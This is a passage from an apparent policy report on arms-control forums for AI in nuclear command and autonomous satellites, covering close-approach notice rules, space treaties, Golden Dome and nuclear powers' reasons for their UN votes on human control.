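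Having several forums helps for that purpose. Governments were able to take the promise of human control from an NPT paper to Seoul and then into the preamble of a UN resolution. If the NPT review had been the only forum, the promise might have remained a statement by three governments. Specialists can also keep working in one forum when another fails, as they did in June 2026, a month after the NPT conference collapsed.

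Campaigners often cite landmines as a reason for negotiating outside an existing forum. When the parties to the conventional weapons convention agreed only on modest limits in 1996, Canada and other governments negotiated a complete ban outside it and signed it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban still prevented a great deal of harm because dozens of other countries had been using or producing mines. This approach is much less suited to nuclear command, because only nine states have such systems and a treaty that none of them joined would not change the software they use.

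Having several forums also makes it easier for states to avoid the question. Russia called resolution 80/23 premature because the nuclear powers had not first discussed the subject among themselves, yet it belongs to the P5 process and could propose that discussion at any time. Similarly, it has argued for years that talks on autonomous weapons belong in the conventional weapons convention, where it can withhold consensus. The United States objects to UN governance of AI, but it has also turned down the latest REAIM text, which was not a UN document. France and the United Kingdom voted against a resolution that quoted their own promise with approval.

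Russia has a reasonable point that officials who know how warning systems work should discuss them before 193 governments vote on the details, and secrecy is a good reason to start in a small group. But a government that makes this argument sincerely should be willing to put the subject on the smaller group's agenda and name a date for discussing it. The other P5 states could ask Russia to do so at their next meeting, and non-nuclear states could ask all five at the next NPT preparatory meeting whether the discussion had taken place.

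## Where could autonomy in space security systems be discussed?

Governments discuss weapons in space in different UN bodies from those that handle nuclear weapons and military AI. By mid-2025 none of these bodies had looked at AI in space security in detail, according to *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for UNIDIR (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025). The best candidate for this discussion is a working group in Geneva on preventing an arms race in outer space. Close approaches between satellites are already on its agenda, so governments would only have to ask what changes when software is flying one of the satellites. But after two years the group has produced little beyond that agenda.

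### One satellite approaches another

Satellites that inspect, refuel or repair others need abilities that an attacker would also want. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, gives the example of a spacecraft whose robotic arm, designed to remove debris, could also damage a working satellite. An observer on the ground sees only that one object is approaching another.

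Autonomous software could bring one country's satellite close to another's without its operators having planned it. In a hypothetical case, an American inspection satellite is on its way to photograph a dead spacecraft about 36,000 km above the equator, where satellites stay over the same spot on Earth. Its operators have chosen the destination and left the route to the software. The software predicts a collision with debris and switches to a safer path that passes close to a Chinese satellite that watches for missile launches.

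Chinese trackers notice the new path a few hours later. From the path alone, they can't tell whether the American satellite is avoiding debris, spying, malfunctioning or preparing to blind China's warning system before an attack. Chinese officials could ask the United States. But no American chose the path, so the satellite's operators might have to download and study the software's records before they could give an honest answer.

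In the meantime, China could wait, move its satellite or disable the American one. Moving would use fuel and might interrupt the watch for missiles, and American officers might wonder why China was repositioning a warning satellite. Disabling the American satellite would be an attack prompted by a piece of debris. The encounter could go wrong even faster if the Chinese satellite also had software that dodged automatically, because each program would be reacting to the other.

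Prior notice would change what the Chinese trackers could infer. In a made-up example, one close approach in 100 is hostile on a quiet day and one in five during a crisis. Governments agree to announce close approaches in advance. Most peaceful operators give notice, as do 10% of attackers, who use it as cover. The table gives the chance that an approach is hostile under these assumptions.

| What the trackers know | Quiet day | Crisis |
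|---|---|---|
| No system of notice exists | 1% | 20% |
| The operator gave notice (80% of peaceful operators do) | 0.1% | 3% |
| The operator gave no notice (80% of peaceful operators do) | 4% | 53% |
| The operator gave no notice (99% of peaceful operators do) | 48% | 96% |

Giving advance notice of a satellite's movements removes most of the suspicion from its operator. But the more reliably peaceful operators give notice, the more alarming silence becomes, even when it is an honest lapse. Software that changes a satellite's course by itself would cause such lapses, because an announced flight plan would be out of date as soon as the software changed it. Notice for an autonomous satellite should therefore describe the limits on what the software may do, such as the dates, the region of orbit and the satellites it must never approach.

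An agreed minimum distance would also help, because trackers can measure it without knowing anyone's intentions. If one satellite came within 50 km of another and kept closing at one metre per second, the second satellite's owner would have about 14 hours to ask questions, or 83 minutes at ten metres per second. Engineers could also program the distance into an autonomous satellite as a fixed rule, which it might follow more reliably than a hurried human controller would. The rule would not stop a laser or jammer that works from farther away.

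Recent incidents suggest that a spacecraft's purpose can be hard to infer even when all the satellites involved belong to one country. In March 2025, some American officials accused China of practising "dogfighting" in space after five Chinese spacecraft manoeuvred around each other. Raju objects that there was no opponent and no evidence that China was preparing for combat. This is a fair criticism of the word, although armed forces do practise on their own equipment. The same year, China gave so little information about a refuelling spacecraft that American experts had to speculate about its purpose. By contrast, in September 2025 an American satellite approached a British military communications satellite for an inspection that both governments had agreed to and later reported as a success.

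There is also a good argument for autonomy in orbit. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega point out that the operator of a satellite in low orbit may have only minutes to respond to an incoming weapon, so waiting for instructions from the ground could be disastrous. If a warning satellite can protect itself, an enemy has less reason to attack it. But engineers have few chances to train AI in space conditions, and the chips that advanced AI needs do not yet tolerate enough radiation. For now, much onboard autonomy may be fairly simple software. The encounter would have gone much the same with such software, because a fixed rule for avoiding debris would have sent the American satellite down the same path.

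### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The basis of space law is still the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which governments negotiated before anyone had put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and it bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Participants in a discussion described in GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* said the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is important because such a weapon would be permanently deployed, unlike a missile in a silo. They said its target would therefore have less warning and more doubt about the owner's intentions.

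The treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. On 14 September 2026, the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, revealed that the United States had put some there. He called them "on-orbit space control weapons" but did not describe them (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*). The stated reason was to counter threats from Russia and China (Randolph, 2026, *It's official*).

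China tested a space-based weapon in low orbit the next month, according to American officials and a Reuters report based on anonymous sources. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said China had tried to conceal the test and that the weapon was for missile defence. Asked about the test, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman neither confirmed nor denied it, but rejected "baseless hype" about a Chinese threat in space, according to Global Times' *China urges countries to oppose weaponization of outer space* (2026). Some analysts see the test as a reply to Meink. Its timing might have been, but an orbital weapon takes more than a month to develop.

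Close approaches are almost as free of rules. Raju finds no explicit duty to announce one or to keep any distance from another country's spacecraft. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for others and to consult them before an activity that could cause harmful interference, but the state planning the activity decides whether it could. In the invented encounter, the Americans would have had no reason to consult anyone, because they didn't know their satellite would change course.

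Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies international law, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, to everything states do in space. An attack by an autonomous satellite would therefore be no more lawful than one ordered by a human commander. The law does not settle how the affected state should tell an attack from a software fault.

If the two satellites collided, the Liability Convention of 1972 would apply. It requires a state to pay for any damage its space objects cause on the ground, but for damage in orbit only if the state was at fault. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega think AI will make fault harder to establish, since even a reliable and well-tested system may make a decision that leads to damage. A minimum distance between satellites would simplify the legal argument, because coming closer than that would be evidence of fault whatever the software was doing.

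None of these treaties mentions AI. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) want the Outer Space Treaty updated. *Artificial Intelligence and International Space Law* (Koskina, 2026) proposes a new treaty on AI or an addition to existing space law, which governments could also use when they license satellites. National licensing is the fastest of these routes because a government would not need another country's consent. It could refuse a licence to any private satellite whose software may steer it towards a foreign spacecraft without human approval. But military satellites, which matter most for nuclear warning, usually do not need a licence.

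### What is known about automation in Golden Dome?

Golden Dome would put interceptors in orbit. President Trump's order for it widened the aim of American missile defence from stopping small attacks by countries like North Korea to stopping any aerial attack on the United States, including by Russia and China. Trump put the cost at $175 billion, while the independent estimates Raju cites range from $161 billion to $542 billion. Raju also reports that many experts doubt the interceptors would work reliably.

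The United States has published very little about how much of the system would be automatic, and the order sets no rule on who or what would decide to fire. Most of what outsiders can say comes from arithmetic. Suppose a missile's motors burn for four minutes, satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and work out its track, and the nearest interceptor needs two and a half minutes to reach it. That leaves 45 seconds for everything else, including any human decision. If the motors burned for only three minutes, they would stop 15 seconds before the interceptor arrived, even if no time were spent on a decision.

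Governments could discuss the choices people make before the system fires, such as when to switch it to automatic fire and what it may shoot at, because a mistake would directly affect other countries. In its first minutes, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile. If countries announced their space launches to each other in advance, the software could check a detected launch against a list of expected ones. An enemy might list a missile launch as a space launch, so a listing would not prove peaceful intent, but a human could at least set the software not to fire automatically at listed launches.

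Russian and Chinese officials have objected to the interceptors themselves and to their effect on the nuclear balance. A Russian official said the programme "puts an end to the prospects of strategic offensive arms reduction" and might force Russia to enlarge its arsenal. In May 2025 the two governments jointly accused the United States of turning space into "an arena for armed confrontation". The Chinese government repeated in a paper that November that the programme threatened the strategic balance. Both governments have worried about American missile defences since the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because even an imperfect defence might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

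Raju cautions that Golden Dome may not change Russian and Chinese arsenals much, since both countries were already modernising their nuclear forces, but also warns that it gives others a reason to build similar weapons. If Paparo is right about the purpose of the October test, China is now building them. Two countries could then each have interceptors passing over the other's territory, with software controlling when they fire.

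An interceptor fast enough to hit a missile might also be able to hit a satellite, so other governments will probably treat the interceptors as anti-satellite weapons, whatever the United States intends. That would make the interceptors targets and give the United States a reason to let them defend themselves automatically.

### A treaty or rules of behaviour?

Russia and China first proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised their draft in 2014. The treaty would ban placing any weapon in orbit and using or threatening force against space objects. The United States and most of its allies have preferred to start with voluntary norms, or agreed standards of behavior.

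The United States objects that the draft does not define a space weapon comprehensively, omits some threats to satellites and has no strong means of verification. The second objection mainly concerns missiles fired at satellites from the ground. China and Russia have both tested such missiles, and the draft would let any country keep them.

Servicing satellites show why space weapons are hard to define. The 2014 draft counts an object as a weapon if it was produced or converted to damage or disrupt other objects. A repair satellite with a robotic arm would therefore be legal until its owner converted it. On an autonomous satellite, that conversion might require only a software update, which no inspector on the ground could see.

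The Russian and Chinese objections to norms also have some merit. A government can drop a voluntary promise at any time, and the word "responsible" makes it easy for Western countries to judge everyone else. China argues that diplomats should instead discuss what is legal and illegal. A ban on weapons in orbit would also have covered the American weapons that Meink revealed, while a norm about behaviour would let them stay as long as they did nothing threatening.

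The best-known norm is a moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from the ground, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The crew of the International Space Station, which included Russians, had to take shelter. In April 2022, the United States promised not to carry out such tests, and more than thirty countries later made the same promise. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to do the same. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had carried out such a test in 2019, abstained.

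The moratorium is easy to monitor because a destructive test leaves debris that many countries can track. It applies however the weapon works, so it would cover an AI-guided interceptor without mentioning AI. But the moratorium still lets countries build and deploy the missiles, test them without hitting anything, and attack one satellite with another. The United States had also shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, so it gave up less than a country that had yet to prove its weapon. The moratorium still helps everyone with satellites, because debris from a test can hit anyone's spacecraft, including those of the country that ran it.

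A norm against unannounced close approaches would be harder to monitor than the moratorium, because it requires good tracking and agreement about what counts as close. It would still suit autonomous satellites much better than a ban on weapons would, because trackers can observe where a satellite goes but not what its software is for.

A treaty could regulate behaviour as well as objects, for example by obliging its parties to keep a minimum distance or announce their manoeuvres. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea set binding rules on how ships behave without limiting the ships themselves. Yet the two camps often conflate the choice between regulating objects and regulating behaviour with the choice between a treaty and voluntary promises. Raju finds no contradiction between the two positions, although UN diplomats have struggled to reconcile them.

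Votes in the General Assembly show how much the governments disagree. The Assembly has adopted a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space every year since the 1980s. In its First Committee in 2025, only the United States and Israel voted against it, and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation objected to the text's mention of the Russian-Chinese draft, which it called "a failure". The United States had given a similar reason for voting against the resolution in 2018.

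American allies that favour norms would also find it awkward to criticise a Chinese weapon in orbit while saying nothing about an American one. Raju notes that no American ally took a public position on Golden Dome in 2025, apart from a Canadian minister who thought Canada should join. Canada has been one of the most active supporters of responsible behaviour in space.

### Two years in Geneva

Space security has been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament since 1981, but the Conference is deadlocked, so most of the work has moved to temporary groups. In 2013, a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on voluntary measures such as giving notice of manoeuvres that might endanger other countries' spacecraft. A working group open to all UN members met from 2022 to 2023. Its mandate, set out in Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group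 on Reducing Space Threats* (2025), was to review existing rules and threats and recommend norms of responsible behaviour, but it ended without an agreed report.

A smaller expert group then considered what a binding agreement might contain. It did agree on a report in August 2024, but the report mainly recommended that governments study its contents and consider the measures further, according to a study guide by the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025).

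By then governments had approved two new working groups, one to continue the work on norms and the other to pursue a treaty. Brazil and Egypt led an effort to merge them into a single group, whose task is to recommend ways of preventing an arms race in outer space "in all its aspects". The group is to meet for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office, and half of those 40 days have now passed.

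The first session, in April 2025, did not get beyond procedure. Delegations could not agree on an agenda or on whether to admit non-governmental organisations, and they held part of the meeting in private. *Open in Name Only* (West, 2025), a report for the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, notes that the session was meant to get governments past their disagreement over legal and non-legal measures. Experts reported that Russia kept raising procedural objections while many other countries wanted to start.

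In July 2025 the group settled its procedure in only a day, and more than 50 countries spoke. A compromise described in *Space Security in Geneva* (Samson and West, 2025) made this possible. The group would discuss binding obligations on one track and voluntary measures on another, with many topics on both, including the risk from proximity operations, or close approaches.

Samson and West think the duplication could eventually help the two tracks converge. It could be particularly useful for close approaches, where governments could try out a notice period or a minimum distance as a voluntary measure and then negotiate a binding version once they knew it worked. Türkiye has already suggested that countries notify and consult each other about high-risk manoeuvres.

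But the group's discussion might become narrow. At the July session, Russia argued that interpreting the "due regard" rule in Article IX amounted to revising international law and was outside the group's mandate. The United Kingdom, Austria and the Netherlands replied that lawyers interpret treaties all the time. If the group may not discuss what "due regard" requires, it cannot discuss whether a country shows due regard when it launches an autonomous satellite that chooses its own route past other people's spacecraft.

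The American delegation spoke only once, in a right of reply, and nobody mentioned Golden Dome by name. The group's chair briefed the First Committee that autumn. When the committee's chair then invited comments and questions, no delegation asked to speak, according to a United Nations transcript.

Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that works on the sustainable use of space, gave the group more concrete ideas in July 2026. Its *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) asked governments to consider announcing launches, manoeuvres and close approaches in advance where possible, and to refrain from approaching another country's satellite without its consent. The foundation also proposed that governments send notices of close approaches under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, which would not require negotiating a new system. Article XI already asks states to inform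 the UN secretary-general about their space activities as far as is feasible and practicable, and the secretary-general passes the information on.

Article XI would work well for a refuelling mission planned months ahead, but it would be far too slow for a satellite that had just changed its own course. For such cases, operators would also need a way to contact each other directly. The words "feasible and practicable" let a government withhold anything it considers a military secret.

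*Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (Reitmann, 2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, reports that Canada and Pakistan presented working papers at an event during the same session. VCDNP also offered delegates draft wording, based on a review of the norms that governments had discussed since 2012. Pakistan's interest is encouraging because Pakistan has nuclear weapons and often sides with the countries that want a treaty.

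Even so, the talks had yielded "arguably very little" by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), a summary of reporting by the trade publication Breaking Defense. It quotes Jessica West's impression that the opposing governments live in two different worlds. News of the Chinese test had come out only days earlier.

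AI was not among the topics governments had planned for 2026, but the item on proximity operations is broad enough to include it. A delegation could begin by asking the others whether their satellites may approach a foreign spacecraft without human approval. A country could answer without revealing anything about its software, and a refusal would also be informative. The American weapons in orbit make the question more urgent but may also make the United States less willing to answer.

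### The civil committee and smaller talks

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which meets in Vienna, has a better record. It negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, and in 2019 it agreed on 21 guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities, even though it decides by consensus and Russia, China and the United States are all members. The guidelines encourage operators to share contact details and to check for possible collisions throughout a flight.

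COPUOS has a civil remit. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega explain that UN diplomats distinguish space safety, which concerns accidents, from space security, which concerns deliberate harm. COPUOS deals with safety and reports to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, while the First Committee handles disarmament. Some languages use the same word for safety and security, which adds confusion.

An autonomous satellite can fall on both sides of this division. In the invented encounter, it was avoiding debris, which is a question of safety, but the Chinese trackers had to treat its approach as a possible attack. Diplomats in Vienna could discuss the software that caused the manoeuvre, and those in Geneva how China should interpret it.

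COPUOS is still the right place for part of the problem. Its members could agree on which of two automated satellites should move when both predict a collision, as sailors have rules for which ship gives way. They could also agree on a standard message for operators to send when software changes a satellite's course. Military operators could then adopt the same rules without discussing their missions. Secure World Foundation points out that officials deliberately aligned the 2019 guidelines with the 2013 experts' report on security, so the two bodies have cooperated in this way before. In September 2025, diplomats and experts from 18 countries met to look for ways to make progress in the Geneva talks, and VCDNP's *Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (2025) lists learning from COPUOS's successes among their priorities.

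The talks on autonomous weapons could in principle cover an orbital interceptor that picks its own target, because it would carry no nuclear warhead. But the governments in those talks have only just agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. They are unlikely to complicate it by including satellites.

Raju sees more promise in talks between China and European countries, which could start bilaterally by discussing what terms mean. This is sensible because China says it supports UN governance of space, and several European governments have long wanted norms. France and the United Kingdom also have nuclear weapons and now want the means to disable an adversary's satellites, so they would also have capabilities to explain. A modest first agreement could cover a single planned close approach. Each side would announce its satellite's limits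 and tell the other afterwards whether the software had kept to them.

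## What reasons do the nuclear powers give for not negotiating limits?

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command. Yet at least five of them (China, France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States) have said publicly that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Several gave their reasons in explanations of vote, short speeches that countries may make before or after the Assembly's First Committee votes. Each delegation gets five minutes to cover all the resolutions on nuclear weapons, so most spent only a few sentences on AI. The speeches are still the fullest public account of these states' reasons, but the arguments a government is willing to defend in public may not be the ones that decided its vote.

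### How can a government vote against its own promise?

France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, saying that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The French delegate gave this reason on behalf of all three in *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), and repeated their 2022 promise to keep human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision.

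A government can make such a promise sincerely and still reject a resolution that demands human control, because the two may cover different things. Suppose a president has ordered a launch and software reroutes the order around a jammed satellite in two seconds. The president made the decision, so the software is consistent with the statement on human control that Biden and Xi accepted in Lima. The promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States would cover the rerouting only if those three governments considered it a "critical" action.

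The resolution goes further, because its first operative paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems themselves. A critic could use it to argue that a person must approve, or at least watch, every change of route. A government that wanted the software would therefore have a reason to vote no even if it never intended to let a machine order a launch.

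None of the three governments made this argument in public. It is an inference from differences between their wording and the resolution's, and it may give them too much credit. Their stated objection, that the resolution leaves out the benefits of AI, has some basis because the text mentions only one benefit.

But some other countries made the same complaint and still voted yes. Australia, an American ally, thought the text needed more balance but supported the resolution because it sent a "demand signal" for human control, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland said the text could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on one preamble paragraph, which it thought confused general digital risks with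 the particular weaknesses of AI. Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities.

A government that objected only to the missing benefits could therefore have abstained, or voted yes and recorded its objection. France, the United Kingdom and the United States must have had another reason to vote no.

The three states differed on the milder resolution on military AI, which urged states to address both the "opportunities and challenges" of the technology. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose it or abstain, which fits their stated objection that the stronger text lacked balance. The United States voted against the milder text too, so a lack of balance cannot explain its position.

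France and the United Kingdom would also lose less than the United States from limits on warning software. Both rely mainly on submarines that could retaliate after an attack, and neither plans to launch on warning. They may have cared more about solidarity with the United States than about any particular use of AI, though neither has said so.

All three may also have distrusted the text's supporters. Mexico, which proposed it, is a leading supporter of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and told the committee that everyone should read the draft in the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament. In the same joint statement, France, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected four other resolutions for mentioning the ban treaty, which they do not regard as an effective disarmament measure. A nuclear power might still see the AI resolution as a first step in a campaign against its arsenal,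 and the preamble, which begins with the total elimination of nuclear weapons, gives some grounds for this view. But that objection is to the preamble, so it would not prevent the three from offering their own text containing only the promise.

### The American case against UN rules

The United States gave a much broader reason for voting against the milder resolution. Its delegation said in its *Explanation of vote After the vote* that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also called the United States the "gold standard" for military uses of AI, saying that the country's armed forces were the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and adopt ethical principles for AI.

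This was a strong reaction to a resolution whose main practical step was a three-day meeting with no power to decide anything. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden, so the change of president explains the vote better than the resolution's text does. The Arms Control Association links the vote to Trump's call to win a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would threaten their work.

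The argument from the AI race is roughly that AI will greatly influence which country has the strongest armed forces, and that the United States is ahead. On this view, any limit would hold back the United States more than its rivals and give them time to catch up. A limit that nobody could check would be worse still, because the United States might comply while China cheated.

These claims are much more convincing for conventional targeting than for nuclear warning. Faster American targeting software gives the United States an advantage over its enemy, but American warning software that raises fewer false alarms of nuclear attack also makes Russia and China safer, just as better Russian and Chinese warning software makes the United States safer. Countries would give up even less by promising that only humans can order a launch.

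The United States has one good reason to worry about wider limits, though its delegation did not raise it. Most of its nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces, so a rule about AI in nuclear command could restrict the network the country is building for conventional war. A rule limited to a nuclear function, such as confirming an attack, would reduce this problem.

Trump rejected global AI rules during a visit to Shenzhen in November 2026, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two leaders also agreed during the visit that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

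Someone who believes in the race could sensibly accept the understanding with Xi and refuse a UN rule. The understanding does not restrict American companies, and no outside body can interpret it or report that the United States has broken it. It also applies to China, the rival that worries American officials most. A UN rule might restrict companies as well as armed forces, and countries with little AI would help to write it.

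The American delegation also said it welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN. That is harder to reconcile with the US refusal to endorse the REAIM declaration three months later. So far, the only talks on military AI that the Trump administration has clearly welcomed are those with China.

### What does Russia want to discuss first?

Russia gave the most detailed explanation of any nuclear power. Its delegate offered several objections, which UN Transcripts records in an automatic English version:

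- It is counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider question of strategic stability.
- The states that have nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion, because the issues are "extremely sensitive".
- The resolution is premature, since it prejudges the outcome of broader talks on military AI.
- Governments do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

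The last objection is the strongest, because experts do disagree about what counts as AI. But it hardly applies to a promise limited to launch decisions, which would cover any machine and so need no definition of AI.

Russia has not applied the objection consistently either. In November 2026 a different UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Russia proposed the draft even though governments still disagreed about what counts as AI. The draft leaves out military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected to it. Russia could correctly reply that a loose definition does less harm in a text on civilian technology than in one on nuclear command. Even so, it apparently considers the UN a suitable place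 to discuss AI as long as the discussion does not cover its own armed forces.

The objection about strategic stability is a form of linkage. Russia has long wanted any talks on nuclear weapons to cover missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. This makes some sense, because American interceptors in orbit would put Russia under more pressure to react quickly to a warning, and so give it more use for fast software. But if officials had to settle missile defence before they could discuss false alarms, they might never get to discuss them.

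Russia also opposed a separate resolution, which would have created a group of experts to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. It argued that technical work should not start before governments know what a future treaty would contain. On AI, it wants governments to agree on definitions before they make commitments. If Russia applied both rules to AI in nuclear command, technical work and an agreement would each have to wait for the other.

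It is less clear what Russia accepts than what the other large powers accept. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, and it agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks in the declaration with Trump and Xi. But it has not joined the public statements committing states to keep humans in control as militaries adopt AI. Its Perimeter system may be part of the reason. Any such promise would invite questions about how much freedom the system gives the crew of a reserve command post, and Russia gains some deterrence from leaving that uncertain. This is a guess, since no Russian official has given it as a reason.

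### China and the fear of disclosure

China abstained on the resolution, although the preamble cites China's own statement with the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers but gives no details. Better clues come from China's explanation of its vote against another resolution that week, Japan's general plan for moving towards a world without nuclear weapons.

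China objected there to the passages on transparency. Its delegate argued that nuclear powers differ in the size of their forces, their policies and the threats they face, so no single standard of openness can suit them all, and each should choose what to disclose in light of its own circumstances. The resolution on AI asks nuclear powers to publish policies on their command systems, which is close to the kind of request China resists.

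The military argument for this is reasonable. A country with a small arsenal depends more on secrecy, because an attacker who learned how its command system worked might be able to disable most of its forces at once. An attacker who knew that one AI model combined the data from two kinds of sensor would also know which model to deceive.

However, China could have met the request without revealing anything to an attacker by publishing the Lima sentence as national policy and adding that it applies to every part of its forces.

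China's distrust of the United States probably matters too. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025), China's ambassador complained that an unnamed country was using cybersecurity to suppress others, and warned of "bloc confrontation". He was speaking about cyberspace, but Chinese officials have a similar complaint about American restrictions on AI chips. They may suspect that an American request for openness about military AI is meant to reveal where China is behind.

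China accepts only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that AI in general should remain under human control. It has not said publicly which parts of its warning system a human must check, and its abstention allows it to keep that private.

### India and Pakistan

India gave the clearest explanation of the countries that abstained. Its delegate told the committee that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons, and accepted that AI in nuclear command "raises questions". But India thought the subject needed more discussion because governments do not share an understanding of the main concepts. It also thought that AI could improve nuclear command systems, and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized", as UN Transcripts records.

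India's abstention on the resolution is largely consistent with this policy, since India accepts the principle but doubts the text. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because politicians keep tight control of the weapons and the country's military AI industry is still young. But it also argues that India should avoid a rigid doctrine while China and Pakistan adopt new technology, and should upgrade its command systems so they would survive an attack, an option that abstaining keeps open.

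India's status may complicate this, though. The resolution asks "nuclear-weapon States" to publish their policies, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of that term excludes India. Four days before explaining its abstention, India told the same committee that it was a responsible nuclear weapon state and did not need others to grant it that status. If India stands by that statement, the request should apply to it too. A short document containing what its delegate said about human decisions would be a good start.

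Pakistan's abstention is odd because it has asked for stricter rules than any other nuclear-armed state discussed here. In September 2025 its defence minister told the UN Security Council that applications of AI "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited" (Hashmi, 2025, *At United Nations, Pakistan Pushes For UN Charter's Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence*). In a submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan also named the integration of AI with nuclear command as a strategic risk.

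Mennesson and Harjani report two reasons for Pakistan's abstention. Pakistan thought the text too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. This is a fair point, since AI that helps India find Pakistani missiles could be more dangerous than AI inside either country's command centre. Pakistan also objected that the resolution ignored differences in how nuclear powers run their command systems and how much they disclose. The first objection supports a broader rule and the second a looser one, but both make sense for the weaker side in a rivalry, because Pakistan would gain from limits on India's AI and lose from revealing how its own forces work.

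Pakistan applies the same logic to another treaty. It rejects a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons unless the ban also covers existing stocks, because a ban on production alone would preserve the advantage of countries that already have more. It calls such a ban "cost-free for its proponents". A pause on new AI in nuclear command might meet the same objection if it let other countries keep what they had already installed.

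### Old disputes that hold up new talks

When the large powers discuss limits, they usually begin with warhead numbers, and their cooperation on these has declined. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

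The expiry of New START made talks on AI harder because it ended the commission where American and Russian specialists met regularly to settle questions about definitions and equipment. The commission would have been a natural place to discuss what each side means by human control. Without the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, each government also relies more on its own intelligence to estimate the other's arsenal, so errors by the software that analyses satellite images matter more.

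The nuclear powers have set conditions for negotiating a successor to New START that no single government can meet. The United States wants a new agreement to include China. China says that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make substantial cuts. Russia has argued that British and French weapons should count too, and has linked arms control to Western policy on Ukraine.

Even non-binding wording about who should negotiate can lead states to withhold support. Japan's 2025 resolution called for a new arms control framework and mentioned "the three states with the largest nuclear arsenals". China voted against the resolution, saying the phrase would help a certain superpower avoid its duty to disarm. South Africa abstained, partly because the text no longer called for a successor to New START between the United States and Russia alone.

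China's much smaller arsenal explains much of its position. In early 2025 China had a stockpile of about 600 warheads, the United States about 3,700 and Russia about 4,300. An equal limit of 1,550 for all three would be hard to defend in Washington, because China could more than double its arsenal. A freeze at existing levels would keep China permanently behind the other two, which would be hard to defend in Beijing.

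The American complaint is also accurate, since China is building up its nuclear forces faster than any other country and has disclosed little about its plans. The American delegate told the committee in November 2025 that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the refusal of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control. The delegate also accused Russia of testing its Poseidon torpedo while the committee was meeting.

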